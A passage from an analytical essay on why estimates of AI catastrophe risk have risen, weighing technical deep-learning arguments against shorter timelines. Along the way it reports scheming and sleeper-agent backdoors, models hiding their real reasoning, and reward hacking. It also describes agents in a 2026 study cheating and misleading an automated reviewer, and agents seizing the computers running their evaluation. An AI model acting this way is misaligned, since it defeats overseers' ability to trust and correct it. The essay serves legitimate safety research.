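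The count of goals applies to any method that selects an AI by its behaviour, including methods that don't use neural networks. But whether the method favours schemers among the well-behaved candidates is a technical question, and the answer might differ between deep learning and other methods.

### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, think the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their main objection to the counting argument is that the same reasoning gives a false prediction about ordinary networks. There are vastly more ways for a network to do well on its training examples and badly on new ones, which is called overfitting, than to do well on both, so by this reasoning networks should almost always overfit.

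They illustrate this with networks that learn to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million possible rules for assigning a sum to every pair. The training set contained 992 problems. A rule that gets those right can give any answers to the other 99,999,008, and the share of such rules that also get more than half of new problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. But the trained networks generalise to new problems.

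Networks that are nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new data are not hard to find. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained such networks and found that their parameters were often close to those of networks produced by ordinary training. In one example, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, while the bad networks nearby stayed below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training evidently tends strongly towards solutions that generalise.

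Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that all possible outcomes should get the same probability if there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general pattern as concluding that a draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys will probably be an X, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. There was such a reason in the case of overfitting, but researchers had to look at real networks to find it.

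Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, and other defenders of the counting argument replied under Belrose and Pope's post that the argument should count settings of a network's parameters, not the rules those settings produce. Many settings produce the same simple rule, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. It could still favour schemers if a system with a simple, arbitrary goal were easier to specify than one with the intended goal.

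One participant doubted that counting possible goals then added anything to the argument. If a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every possible guess about its chance of heads is wrong, but we can still be confident that it is close to 60%. The participant also pointed to a video game in which an agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was meant to collect was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted those episodes.

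A better reply is that a schemer does not overfit. An overfitted network gives wrong answers to new problems, so researchers can detect and discard it, whereas a schemer would answer them correctly for as long as it thought this served its long-term aim. One would therefore expect good results on new tests from both an honest system and a schemer.

Belrose and Pope also argue directly against scheming. They regard a goal as a description of patterns in a system's behaviour, not as a separate part to which training might give any content. They imagine a hospital system that generates many surgical plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect that if it searched many more plans, it would choose something absurd, such as having staff clean the operating room forever, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital. They add that networks tend to favour shallow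 computations and gradual changes in output, while scheming needs long chains of reasoning and a sudden change of behaviour in response to a subtle cue.

These points count against scheming, but it is unclear how strongly. Belrose has said that the two authors did not mean to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals, and an AI that steadily pursued a harmful aim would be dangerous whatever we called it. There is also evidence that networks can learn to change their behaviour suddenly. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger's team trained language models to behave well when the date indicated training and badly when it indicated real use. In the largest models, this behaviour often survived later safety training. The researchers trained the models to behave this way deliberately, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce the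 same behaviour.

The overfitting comparison seriously weakens the strict counting argument. It doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.1%, because a bad argument for scheming isn't evidence that scheming is almost impossible. The comparison is also less reassuring if AGI doesn't come from deep learning, since the evidence is about how neural networks generalise.

### Language models and human concepts

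Forethought is optimistic about an early AGI on the grounds that training on human writing gives a system a good grasp of human values. The same argument addresses an older worry that programmers would have to specify those values exactly and would leave something out. Developers may instead need only to make a language model act on concepts it already has, such as honesty.

Carlsmith roughly estimates how little of a network's capacity the concept of honesty might take up. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of its capacity for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 of them. Then honesty takes up no more than a millionth of its capacity. Any capable AI would need the concept to understand the world, whether or not it was honest. Giving the AI a simpler goal would therefore save very little capacity, which weakens the argument that schemers are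 more likely because their goals can be simpler.

Ngo and colleagues reply that understanding a goal is different from having it. Training keeps whatever parameter settings score well, and the network doesn't choose the best of the goals it understands. Understanding people better can also help a model earn rewards in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with whoever is asking. This behavior appears in larger models trained on human feedback.

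An AI could also learn a slightly wrong version of the right goal. Ngo and colleagues imagine an AI that values both honesty and making as much money as possible, and can think of many ways to make money. If its idea of honesty differs at all from ours, some of those ways will probably be honest by its standard but not by ours, and it may well choose one of them. This seems to be a serious problem for an AI that pushes one aim to the limit, but less so for one with moderate aims.

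The argument that neural networks learn human concepts should still lower the risk estimate of anyone who mainly feared a machine that could not understand what people meant, but it should lower it less for someone who feared a machine that understood and pursued other goals. The argument also depends more on the training data than on neural networks, since a different kind of system might learn the same concepts from the same data.

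### Opacity

Developers can look up every parameter in a network, but they usually can't tell from the parameters what goals the network has. Ngo and colleagues call present networks effectively black boxes, which nobody can formally verify. This makes the other dangers harder to rule out. If researchers could read a system's goals directly, they could correct a wrong goal and detect a schemer that was hiding its intentions.

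Of the arguments that raise the risk estimate, the argument that neural networks are opaque depends most on how developers build AI. A handwritten program with an explicit goal would be much easier to inspect, although a very large one could also become too complicated for anyone to follow. A program that evolved by mutation and selection might be just as opaque as a neural network.

Networks are in some ways easier to study than people. Developers can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times and change its parameters when they dislike the result. Belrose expects future AIs to be much more aligned than humans because we will have far more control over them. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act, which a monitor can read, but this text may not reflect their real reasoning. Ngo and colleagues describe a study in which language models picked answers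 because the correct one had always been "A", and then gave plausible explanations that did not mention this.

Tests of behaviour can miss serious problems too. In its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents that its models caused in 2026, the AI company Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It also found that the biased reasoning it had identified became less common in its released models over time. The assessment therefore supports the worry about opacity, but it doesn't suggest that models are steadily getting worse.

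### Recent experiments on trained models

The most favourable recent experiment tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model on a single chip for about half an hour, and used the score to improve its next attempt.

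The rules were meant to stop the agents from getting good scores by shortcuts. The agents could not use test questions as training data or have the small model imitate a stronger one. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score it closed, so raising a model from 40% to 70% would close half the gap. Each kind of behaviour had three to five tests, and if a method failed to improve the model's score on even one of them, its overall score was zero.

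For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and nearly all of them did better in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, however, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

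This bears most directly on goal misgeneralisation. When training improved behaviour on a few tests, the improvement carried over to different tests and larger models, as Belrose and Pope would expect. But when the agents worked on only one test for a given behaviour, the improvement did not generalise. So the danger that Ngo and colleagues describe was present, and more varied training greatly reduced it.

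The experiment has little bearing on scheming. Chen and colleagues defined deception as a model under pressure making a false statement that contradicted its internal beliefs. A scheming model could stop doing this in tests and keep its long-term goal. The models in the main experiment were also small, with about two to seven billion parameters, and probably couldn't have carried out a long-term plan. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters a good deal if the worst reward hacking comes from long reinforcement learning.

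They also had a weaker model work on a stronger one. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for this audit, so the result might be less impressive on a different one. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had earlier reported that another automated system reduced sycophancy, political bias and some failures to refuse harmful requests.

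Less reassuringly, Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 monitored attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In ten it built training data to resemble the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about its actions (some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating). None of the methods that the paper reports came from cheating. But the check for cheating also relied on Claude Opus 4.8 and may have missed some cases.

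This is direct evidence of reward hacking on long tasks, even though the agents were doing safety research and had explicit rules. It is also evidence that monitoring can work, at least while the agents make little effort to hide what they are doing. A study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so good results for one model may not hold for an organisation of them.

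### Whether deep learning raised or lowered the risk

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the success of deep learning has raised P(doom) on balance, mainly because neural networks are opaque. Developers produce a network indirectly, through training, so they have few ways to control how it reasons. Bensinger was replying to a writer who had become somewhat less worried because it was unclear which of the old concerns still applied to deep learning systems. Others have become more hopeful because language models seem to understand what we want.

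When GPT-3 was still a standard example of a language model, Bensinger thought that people who took comfort from it often made a mistake. They treated the weakness of existing systems as a reason to think that nobody would ever build the dangerous kind, when it was a reason to expect AGI later. His objection doesn't apply to someone who was reassured by how models behave as they get stronger.

He did accept that deep learning makes it more likely that roughly human-level AGI will exist for a few years before anything far more capable. This barely changed his estimate, because he saw no specific way to use those years to prevent a disaster. One possible way is to have a weaker model align a stronger one, as Chen and colleagues did on a small scale. To answer his concern, this would have to work for problems that no existing test can measure.

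The disagreement is partly about what to compare deep learning with. A neural network looks dangerous compared with a program whose goals anyone can read, but a language model looks fairly safe compared with a system that has learned only from games. If someone accepts both comparisons, the effect on their estimate of conditional risk depends on which kind of AGI they used to expect.

Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to come from deep learning, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, or from a more transparent method, with a 10% risk. Their estimate of the risk conditional on AGI is 20%. If they become certain that AGI will come from deep learning, the estimate rises to 30%, although they have learned nothing new about how dangerous either method is. If they then halve their figure for deep learning because of how language models behave, the estimate falls to 15%, which is lower than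 the original 20%.

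## What evidence would separate the two explanations

Someone who now expects AGI sooner and also gives a higher P(doom) fits both explanations. The earlier date may have raised their P(doom), or arguments about neural networks may have raised it while progress in deep learning made AGI look close. Even if both numbers changed for every respondent in a survey, the results would not show which explanation was right.

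### When timelines and risk change together

The release of a much stronger language model shows how fast AI is improving and suggests that deep learning is a more likely route to AGI. The model's behaviour is also evidence about how well developers can control such systems. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2020), a study of political opinion, calls sudden events like this "compound treatments" because they can affect several beliefs directly. If a person's timelines and risk estimate both changed after a release, they may have drawn two separate conclusions from it or inferred one from the other.

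Coppock and Green also found that opinions can be correlated without changing together. In their survey experiments, information that changed people's views on one issue had little or no effect on their views on related issues, even among members of the political elite, whose opinions were fairly consistent. They suggest that such people may be consistent partly because others criticise them when they aren't. A change in someone's timelines should change their P(doom), since the two are connected by arithmetic, but people who give a figure in conversation may not do the arithmetic. If short timelines and high estimates go together in some community, social pressure might be the reason, and a member who came to expect AGI sooner would not necessarily raise their P(doom).

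Worry about AI can also lead people to expect AGI sooner. Someone alarmed by an argument about scheming may start to follow AI news, meet people who expect AGI soon, and notice AI's successes more than its failures. Short timelines would then seem more believable to them because their risk estimate had risen. Anyone who saw only their old and new estimates could not tell whether their risk estimate or their timelines had changed first.

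He could also have copied both figures from someone else. People without time to study AI reasonably give weight to the estimates of people who study it. Suppose a respected researcher raises her P(doom) after reading about reward hacking, and a hundred people raise theirs because she did. The technical explanation is true of her, but the others may never have heard the argument, and might say they changed their estimates because AGI is close, since that is easier to explain. Their hundred estimates also add very little evidence beyond hers.

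### Changes in the group and its arguments

The average P(doom) can rise even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a survey reaches 90 people who put P(doom) at 5% and expect AGI in 2080, and 10 who put it at 50% and expect AGI in 2040. The average P(doom) is 9.5% and the average date is 2076. If a later survey reaches 70 people from the first group and 30 from the second, the averages become 18.5% and 2068.

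*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* describes a filter that could change a group in this way. People lose interest if they find the first argument for an unusual claim weak, and go on to the next if they find it strong. If half the audience leaves at each round, only 125 people out of 1,000 remain after three rounds, and they have accepted every argument. Most people who know the arguments in depth will then believe the claim, even if most of a random sample would reject it after hearing the whole case. The believers will also feel secure, because sceptics leave at different steps and almost everyone who knows the reply to a given sceptic's objection finds the reply convincing.

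*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on, among other things, their familiarity with AI safety concepts. A single survey like this can show whether familiarity correlates with worry, but both the filter and persuasion would produce that correlation.

People can also keep a conclusion while replacing the arguments for it. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) describes how the case for working on AI changed. The early case, especially in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, was that alignment is difficult and that AI would improve in a sudden jump, which was an assumption. The jump mattered because it could give one system a decisive advantage over everyone else and leave no chance to solve alignment by trial and error. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later dropped this assumption, arguing that misaligned AI could gradually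 displace human values as it spread through the economy. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value.

The newer arguments were generally less detailed, and Adamczewski thought it was often unclear which ones motivated people. They are also mostly general, since misuse and war do not depend on how developers build the AI. Someone could have replaced all their reasons for worrying about AI without hearing an argument about deep learning or changing their timelines.

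*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* treats such replacement of old arguments with new ones as a warning sign. It grew out of a 2019 conference whose attendees had strikingly varied reasons for thinking AI safety important, and its author worried that a field which keeps its conclusion while its reasons change may be rationalising. The author later suggested more innocent causes. Newcomers might have rejected the old arguments and developed their own, some early advocates might have changed their minds, or early writing might have overemphasised one of several arguments its authors held. An early participant in the field replied that many of the supposedly new arguments had been there from the start. A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* similarly thought that people who mainly feared misuse surely existed in 2010, and that the community had since widened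 to include them.

The warning sign is fairly weak evidence of rationalisation. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* itself points out that people in the 1930s could have had several quite different reasons to fear nuclear weapons and still been right to worry. Its author also came to see several of the listed arguments as parts of a single one, so some of the apparent replacement of arguments depends on how one divides them up.

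Stated reasons are a poor guide to what supports an estimate if the estimate stays the same when the reasons change. If someone's P(doom) was 40% when they cited a sudden jump in AI capabilities and is still 40% now that they cite reward hacking, solving reward hacking might not lower it much. People can also support a conclusion in practice while doubting the usual argument for it. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Garfinkel wanted much closer analysis of the arguments before he would urge people to switch into AI work, but he supported the continued growth of AI safety as a field.

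Even a careful reader depends on which arguments other people find and spread, a problem the forecaster Nuño Sempere has raised. Suppose there are ten good deep-learning arguments for danger and ten equally good ones for safety, but twenty researchers are looking for the first kind and only two for the second. Someone who fairly weighs everything in print will probably become more worried. The technical explanation would be true of this reader, but their estimate would have risen because more researchers were looking for arguments for danger.

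### Two paths from an argument to an estimate

A technical argument can change a person's risk estimate directly or by changing their timelines. Suppose a woman reads evidence that neural networks cope well with situations unlike their training. She may conclude that a network that has learned to gather resources will keep doing so after training, and raise her estimate of conditional risk. She may also conclude that larger networks will soon be able to do most intellectual work, and so expect AGI earlier, which would raise her estimate of overall risk too.

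Statisticians call a variable a mediator when it carries part of an effect in this way. To measure how much of the argument's effect passes through her timelines, researchers must be right that timelines influenced risk estimates and not the reverse. They also need people who read the argument not to have already differed from those who didn't, which they can arrange by choosing at random who reads it. The hardest condition to meet is that nothing unmeasured affects both timelines and risk estimates. A gloomy temperament, an employer or a circle of friends could easily affect both.

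Randomly assigning the argument does not guarantee this last condition. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) shows why with an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the second report thought public order more important and were somewhat less tolerant of the Klan, although the difference in tolerance could have been chance. These results do not establish that the report reduced tolerance by making order seem important, because the experimenters assigned only the reports, and a student's political ideology could have influenced both their concern for order and their tolerance of the Klan. *On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis*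 (2022) gives the general requirement, which is to control for every factor that affects both the mediator and the outcome.

Comparing only people who have the same timelines can make an estimate of an argument's effect less accurate. Suppose researchers give a technical argument to 100 people and nothing to another 100. Each group starts with 20 people who are anxious about technology, expect AGI soon and put conditional risk at 30%. The other 80 expect AGI late and put conditional risk at 10%. In the group that receives it, the argument persuades 40 of these 80 to expect AGI soon, but it changes nobody's conditional risk. Average conditional risk is therefore 14% in both groups, so comparing the full groups correctly shows that the argument had no effect on conditional risk.

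Comparing only people who expect AGI soon gives a different answer. In the group that read nothing, these are the 20 anxious people, whose estimates average 30%. In the other group, 60 people expect AGI soon, and their estimates average about 17%. The average is lower only because the argument brought calmer people into the comparison, but the argument seems to have nearly halved conditional risk.

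*Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2026) offers a partial check. It assumes that researchers assign a treatment at random, at least among people with the same background characteristics. If the treatment works only through the measured mediators, and no hidden factor affects both mediators and outcome, then knowing who received the treatment should not help to predict the outcome among people with the same mediators and background. In simulations, the test performed well with a few thousand people. Two real trials failed the test, one of therapy for maternal depression in Pakistan and one of information about social norms on women's employment in Saudi Arabia.

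A large enough version of the imaginary 200-person trial would fail too, because people who read the argument and people who didn't would have different conditional risk estimates even when their timelines match. The researchers would know from the failure that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was the hidden anxiety or a real direct effect of the argument.

### What each explanation predicts

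Evidence from outside a trial can still favour one explanation, because in their pure forms they predict different patterns.

| Evidence | Technical explanation | Timelines explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions about conditional risk for the same arrival period | Conditional risk changes enough to account for most of the change in overall risk | Conditional risk stays about the same |
| Near-deadline and no-deadline estimates | Both change in roughly the same proportion | The near-deadline estimate changes much more |
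| A period when timelines lengthen to where they began | Most of the earlier rise in risk remains | The earlier rise disappears |
| A safety finding that says nothing about timelines | Estimates change noticeably | Estimates hardly change |
| Two surveys of the same people | Estimates rise most for people whose conditional risk rose | Estimates rise most for people whose timelines shortened |

The question about conditional risk has to name an arrival period, such as the 2030s, or answers could rise just because people now expect AGI earlier. Higher estimates for the same period would count strongly against the pure timelines explanation, but they would not prove the technical one, because people might have lost confidence in AI companies or governments without changing their minds about neural networks.

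Comparing a person's risk estimates for different deadlines is useful because it doesn't require them to state their conditional risk. If deep-learning arguments doubled their conditional risk for every arrival date, their estimates for 2035, for 2100 and with no deadline would all double. A much larger rise for 2035 would suggest a change in timelines, but it could also occur because the person thinks the arguments apply only to AGI built with present methods, which an AGI in 2090 might not use. Similar proportional rises are therefore better evidence for the technical explanation than unequal rises are for the timelines explanation.

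If timelines lengthened, we could see whether the earlier rise in estimated risk was reversible. In the earlier example, a person's estimate of overall risk by 2100 rose from 7% to 28.5% because both their timelines and their conditional risk changed. If their timelines return to where they were, the estimate falls only to 21%, since conditional risk is still 30%. If conditional risk had never changed, the estimate would have returned to 7%. However, the disappointing results that lengthened the person's timelines might also make them expect AGI to come from another method, which would complicate the test.

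Safety findings usually also affect beliefs about when AGI will arrive. The experiment in which AI agents found ways to correct other models' bad behaviour is reassuring about alignment, but it is also a reason to expect AGI sooner because it shows that AI can do some research. Discovering a method for reading a network's goals would be a better test if the method didn't help anyone build stronger systems. If risk estimates stayed the same after such a discovery, researchers would still need to check that people had heard of it and believed it. The test would also show only what an estimate depends on now, which could differ from what originally raised it.

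Surveying the same people twice rules out a change in who was surveyed as the reason estimates changed. It also avoids relying on people's memory of their earlier views, which they tend to recall as closer to their present views than they were. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2020) found another problem with asking people how something changed their views. In a 2017 poll in Alabama, 29% of voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Senate candidate, made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock think these voters mostly meant that they supported him anyway. Someone who says that deep learning made them more worried about AI may similarly mean only that they are worried.

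Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their present view and then for the view they would hold without a particular piece of information. In late 2019 they asked 4,034 Americans how strongly they supported the impeachment of Donald Trump, and how they would have answered if they hadn't known about his dealings with Ukraine. The average difference was only 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, and 72% reported no difference. A survey on AI could ask for someone's P(doom), then ask what it would be if they still had their 2020 timelines. The difference would show how much the person thinks the change in their timelines affected their P(doom). Graham and Coppock found this format more accurate than the usual one when they compared both with randomised experiments, but people were still sometimes wrong about what they would have thought.

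### A trial with four groups

Suppose researchers randomly divide people who know little about AI into four groups and ask each person to estimate the overall risk by 2100. The mean estimate is 10% in the group that reads nothing, 14% in the group that reads evidence about timelines, 18% in the group that reads technical arguments, and 24% in the group that reads both.

The timelines evidence alone adds 4 points to the estimate, and the technical arguments alone add 8. If these effects simply added up, the estimate among people who read both would be 22%, but it is 24%. The extra 2 points are an interaction, meaning that each kind of material has a larger effect on people who have also read the other. The timelines evidence adds 6 points for people who have read the technical arguments, and the technical arguments add 10 for people who have read the timelines evidence.

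Some interaction should appear even if neither text made the other more convincing, because overall risk is roughly the probability of AGI multiplied by conditional risk. Suppose the 10% comes from a 50% chance of AGI by 2100 and a conditional risk of 20%. If the timelines evidence raises only the first figure, to 70%, the result is 14%. If the technical arguments raise only the second, to 36%, the result is 18%. Both changes together give 25.2%, which is 3.2 points more than adding the two separate increases would give. The interaction in the trial was slightly smaller, at 2 points. This comparison is rough, because multiplying group averages gives the correct mean only if timelines and conditional risk are unrelated across people.

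The four means show how the texts changed estimates of overall risk, but not which beliefs changed. The 14% could also come from an unchanged 50% chance of AGI and a conditional risk of 28%, if readers concluded that companies would rush to build AGI or use a method that readers consider riskier, as Barnett suggested. The 18% could come from an unchanged conditional risk of 20% and a 90% chance of AGI, if the technical text mainly impressed readers with how capable neural networks are. In that case, the technical arguments would have had the larger effect entirely by changing readers' timelines.

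*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) describes this as a common problem. People who learn one fact about an imaginary situation tend to change their beliefs about its other features. When a survey calls a country a democracy, for example, respondents also change their beliefs about where it is. The researchers should therefore ask all four groups for their timelines and, separately, for their conditional risk in each arrival period. They could then see which answers each text changed and check whether people's overall estimates agree with their other answers. To claim that a change in timelines caused a change in conditional risk, they would still need to rule out hidden factors that affect both.

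Researchers might also want to know how much a given change in timelines raises people's estimates of risk. If the timelines evidence raises participants' probability of AGI by 20 percentage points and their estimate of overall risk by 4, dividing 4 by 20 gives 0.2 points of risk for each point of probability. Vilfort and Zhang, in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, set out conditions for calculations of this kind. Here, the text must affect risk estimates only through timelines, and it must not shorten some people's timelines while lengthening others'. The second condition could easily fail, since a forecast of AGI in 2035 would shorten the timeline of someone who expected it in 2060 but lengthen that of someone who expected it in 2028. Vilfort and Zhang found that two common estimators for trials with an uninformed control group can give some people's effects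 negative weight, which can distort the average.

The comparison between 8 points and 4 also depends on which texts the researchers choose, and stronger evidence about timelines might reverse the result. To explain why estimates rose outside the trial, the researchers would need to know how much of each kind of material people had seen. The trial can't easily include the people who worry most about AI, because they have probably seen plenty of both kinds, yet their changes of mind most need explaining.

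## What people who changed their estimates say moved them

Many of the people most worried about AI have publicly explained why they changed their minds. They have also published dated estimates of when AGI will arrive and how likely catastrophe is. People can be wrong about what changed their minds, so it is useful to compare their explanations with these estimates, which they can't alter after the fact.

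### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on machine learning, used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. According to Analytics India Magazine, he cut this to 5 to 20 years in early 2023, and in a 2024 lecture he gave a 50% chance of it happening within 20 years. In May 2023, Fortune quoted him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people.

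Hinton's timelines became shorter because he changed his mind about neural networks. According to Time (2023), he had always believed that the brain was better than the machines he was building, and that they would improve by becoming more like it. In February 2023 he concluded that digital intelligence might already be the better kind, only smaller. University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* attributes his alarm to the rapid progress of language models and to the ability of digital systems to be copied and to share information. Identical copies of a network can each study something different and then pool the changes to their parameters, whereas people have to pass on what they know slowly, in words.

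The sharing argument depends on how neural networks are built, but it mainly affects estimates of how capable AI will become and how soon, so it raises risk estimates largely through timelines. It may also raise conditional risk, since machines that learn from one another's experience would be harder to outwit. It gives no reason to think that training produces harmful goals, which is what most deep-learning arguments for danger are about.

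Hinton's probabilities have changed less than his timelines. In December 2024 he put the risk of human extinction from AI within thirty years at 10–20%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). A year later he told CNN that he was more worried, because AI had progressed faster than he expected and had become better at reasoning and deceiving people. Yet Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI warns software engineering jobs may shrink sharply by 2026* reports that he again gave 10–20%, this time for AI taking over the world. In September 2026 a BBC presenter asked him about a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He said the figure seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", although nobody knows how to make one, according to NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026).

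Spread evenly, a 10–20% risk over thirty years is roughly 3.5–7% over the first ten, so 10% within a decade is somewhat higher. The timelines explanation predicts that near-term estimates will rise while long-run estimates stay the same. However, the presenter chose both the figure and the deadline, and agreeing that someone else's number is reasonable is a weaker statement than volunteering one. The presenter chose them the day after a researcher resigned from Anthropic saying that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

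Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, chairs the International AI Safety Report. His best-documented change is also about when AI will arrive. In a TED talk quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he said that "we thought AI would happen in decades or centuries", but that it might now be a few years away. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were on the horizon.

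Bengio attached no probability to these statements, so they support the timelines explanation but don't show how much of his concern it accounts for. It could account for a lot, because expecting AGI decades sooner can multiply an estimate of the risk by a near date. Bengio also worries about the kind of AI companies are building, specifically systems that can act as well as answer questions, and this could have raised his conditional risk too.

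### Christiano's steady conditional estimate

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. His record is unusually informative because he has given separate figures for the arrival of powerful AI, for AI takeover if developers are careless, and for AI takeover if they take realistic precautions.

The introduction to Patel's podcast interview *Preventing an AI takeover* gives Paul Christiano's 2023 timelines, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lists his risk estimates from the same year. He gave his latest views in three public lectures in November 2026, which *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces. His newest estimate of when AGI will arrive is from an interview later that month, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises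 in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of very powerful AI | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | About one in three within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Takeover if developers take no precautions (2023) or build AI as fast and easily as they can (2026) | About 50% | About 50% |
| Takeover (2023) or catastrophic loss of control (2026), with realistic precautions | 22%, no deadline | 15% within three years |

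The middle row comes closest to a repeated measure of conditional risk, and it has hardly changed. His estimate of the arrival date has changed a lot. In 2023 his figures implied a takeover risk of around 3% by 2030 (15% of 22%). For the risk to reach 15% within three years at the same 22%, he would need to give such AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving in that time, which seems compatible with a one-in-three chance in the first year alone.

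The reasons he gives for urgency also concern the pace of AI progress. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems did under 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and around 40% by November. He had also put the probability that AI research would keep accelerating at 50%, then raised it to about two-thirds within two months, though he called the data low-confidence.

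Even so, he spent much of the first lecture on technical evidence. He argued that present training produces models that pursue high scores and cheat more and more to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes only makes it cleverer. He also discussed an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. In his view it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles or try to seize full control.

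Someone who expected to see this evidence has no reason to raise their estimate, even if they find it important. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano describes a world very close to the one he might have described in 2016. If so, the technical evidence would help explain why his conditional risk is as high as 50%, and the timelines would explain why he is giving urgent lectures now.

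The two 50% figures still match only roughly. Christiano doubted in 2023 that "no effort" to avoid takeover had a clear meaning, and it is not quite the same condition as going as fast as possible. He also asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. Rounding that coarse could easily hide a real change from 45% to 60%.

Careless comparison of his estimates can also suggest a change that never happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists him at 10–20%, and anyone who compared this with the coin flip of 2026 would think his estimate had tripled. But in the interview quoted by Fortune (2023), 10–20% is the chance of a takeover in which many or most humans die, and in the same interview he put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at up to 50%. His list gives a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages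 its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and takeover accounts for less than half of that. He held these three estimates at about the same time, and they describe different events.

### Yudkowsky and the failure of a research programme

Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about AI years before deep learning became the leading method. He has been reluctant to give percentages, so the record of his views is mostly arguments and tone. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten wrote only that he "seems to think" the risk is above 90%.

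His public statements became much more pessimistic in 2021 and 2022. In late 2021 he described humanity's position as extremely grim. On 1 April 2022 he wrote that his institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would aim to help humanity die with dignity, since he did not expect anyone to solve alignment in time. Because it was April Fools' Day, some readers were unsure how literally to take him, but the long list of reasons he published that June was plainly serious. Some were general, such as the claim that people will not be able to learn by trial and error from an AI that can kill them. Others concerned deep learning, including the difficulty of controlling which goals a network learns and of identifying those goals from its parameters.

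The institute had meanwhile lost confidence in its own research. In 2020 it reported that the main programme it had begun in 2017 had made less progress than it hoped. This could raise estimates of conditional risk without any new argument about neural networks, because people who had counted on a solution now have less reason to expect one. The failure doesn't fit neatly into either explanation, although it is more alarming if there is little time to try something else.

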